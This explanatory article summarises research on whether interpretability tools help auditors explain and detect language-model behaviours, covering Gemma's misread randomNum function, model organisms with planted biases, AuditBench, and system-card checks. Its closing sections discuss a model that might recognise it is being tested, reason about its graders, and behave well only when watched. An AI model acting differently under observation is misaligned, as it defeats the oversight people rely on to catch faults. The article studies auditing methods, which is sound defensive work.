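Karvonen and colleagues tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran language models on many prompts, most of them from real users, and had an AI agent look for unexpected answers. In one case, the model Gemma 3 explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named max and min. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs a and b, the error occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

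The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this with and without three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

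None of the tools improved predictions on either of the two models tested. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings for each tool did not help. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among claims where the feature did cause the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described that causal link in only 0.6%.

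Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools had worked in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that is absent from the prompt, so the auditor can look for such concepts. In the randomNum case, however, the cause was visible in the prompt, and the difficulty was recognising it as the cause.

This is strong evidence against using these tools to explain ordinary mistakes, but weaker evidence against using them to discover hidden tendencies. The test gave the predictor both the behaviour and a possible cause, whereas an auditor may start with neither. It also covered only causes that someone could change in a prompt. The researchers did not let the predictor alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. An auditor, however, could run the experiment.

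Internal tools might still help people think of possible causes to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where an internal tool had done this. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases don't show that internal tools never suggest anything new, but before crediting the tool, an auditor should check whether the cause could be guessed without it.

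Planting a behaviour can also make a model less realistic by damaging its other abilities. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared models whose behaviours had been planted by different training methods. In one set of 19 small models, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. For another set, they retrained 80 models by a different method, and the logit lens became most useful on those whose general abilities had recovered most.

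A damaged model may therefore make an internal tool look worse than it is, while the clear traces left by planting a behaviour may make it look better. Which effect is larger can differ between behaviours. Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases about gender, age and race in a set of models and gave an AI auditor three internal tools. All three helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Models with better medical accuracy revealed more of the racial bias in their activations, while models that were better at general conversation revealed less of the gender bias.

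These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim that preserving a model's abilities causes an audit to succeed. They list AuditBench among the studies that reported only how often the planted behaviour occurred, which is slightly unfair because AuditBench also checked whether its models had become worse at following instructions. Still, no standard correction can turn AuditBench's success rates into a prediction of how an audit of a commercial chatbot would go.

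### Internal readings in a system card

Anthropic used internal readings in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model it released in September 2025, and described them in the model's system card, a document that reports a developer's tests of a model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, the tests in this card and the later one for Claude Mythos 5 included using internal tools on questions whose answers nobody knew. These questions concerned whether a model recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it, reasoning about whoever was grading its answers, and negative emotions that it did not express. Most of the examples came with cautions about how far to trust the tools.

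A model might behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. If it never mentions the test, its answers alone may not show this, so an auditor has good reason to examine its internals. But the auditor has no known answer to check the findings against. In AuditBench, an LLM judge could compare each guess with the planted behaviour, and in the randomNum case, the researchers could rename the inputs. If a tool reports that Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test, the auditor can remove the most obvious signs of testing from the prompt and see whether the tool's reading and the model's behaviour change together. If they do, the reading becomes more credible. If neither changes, the tool may be wrong, or the model may have recognised the test from something the auditor overlooked.
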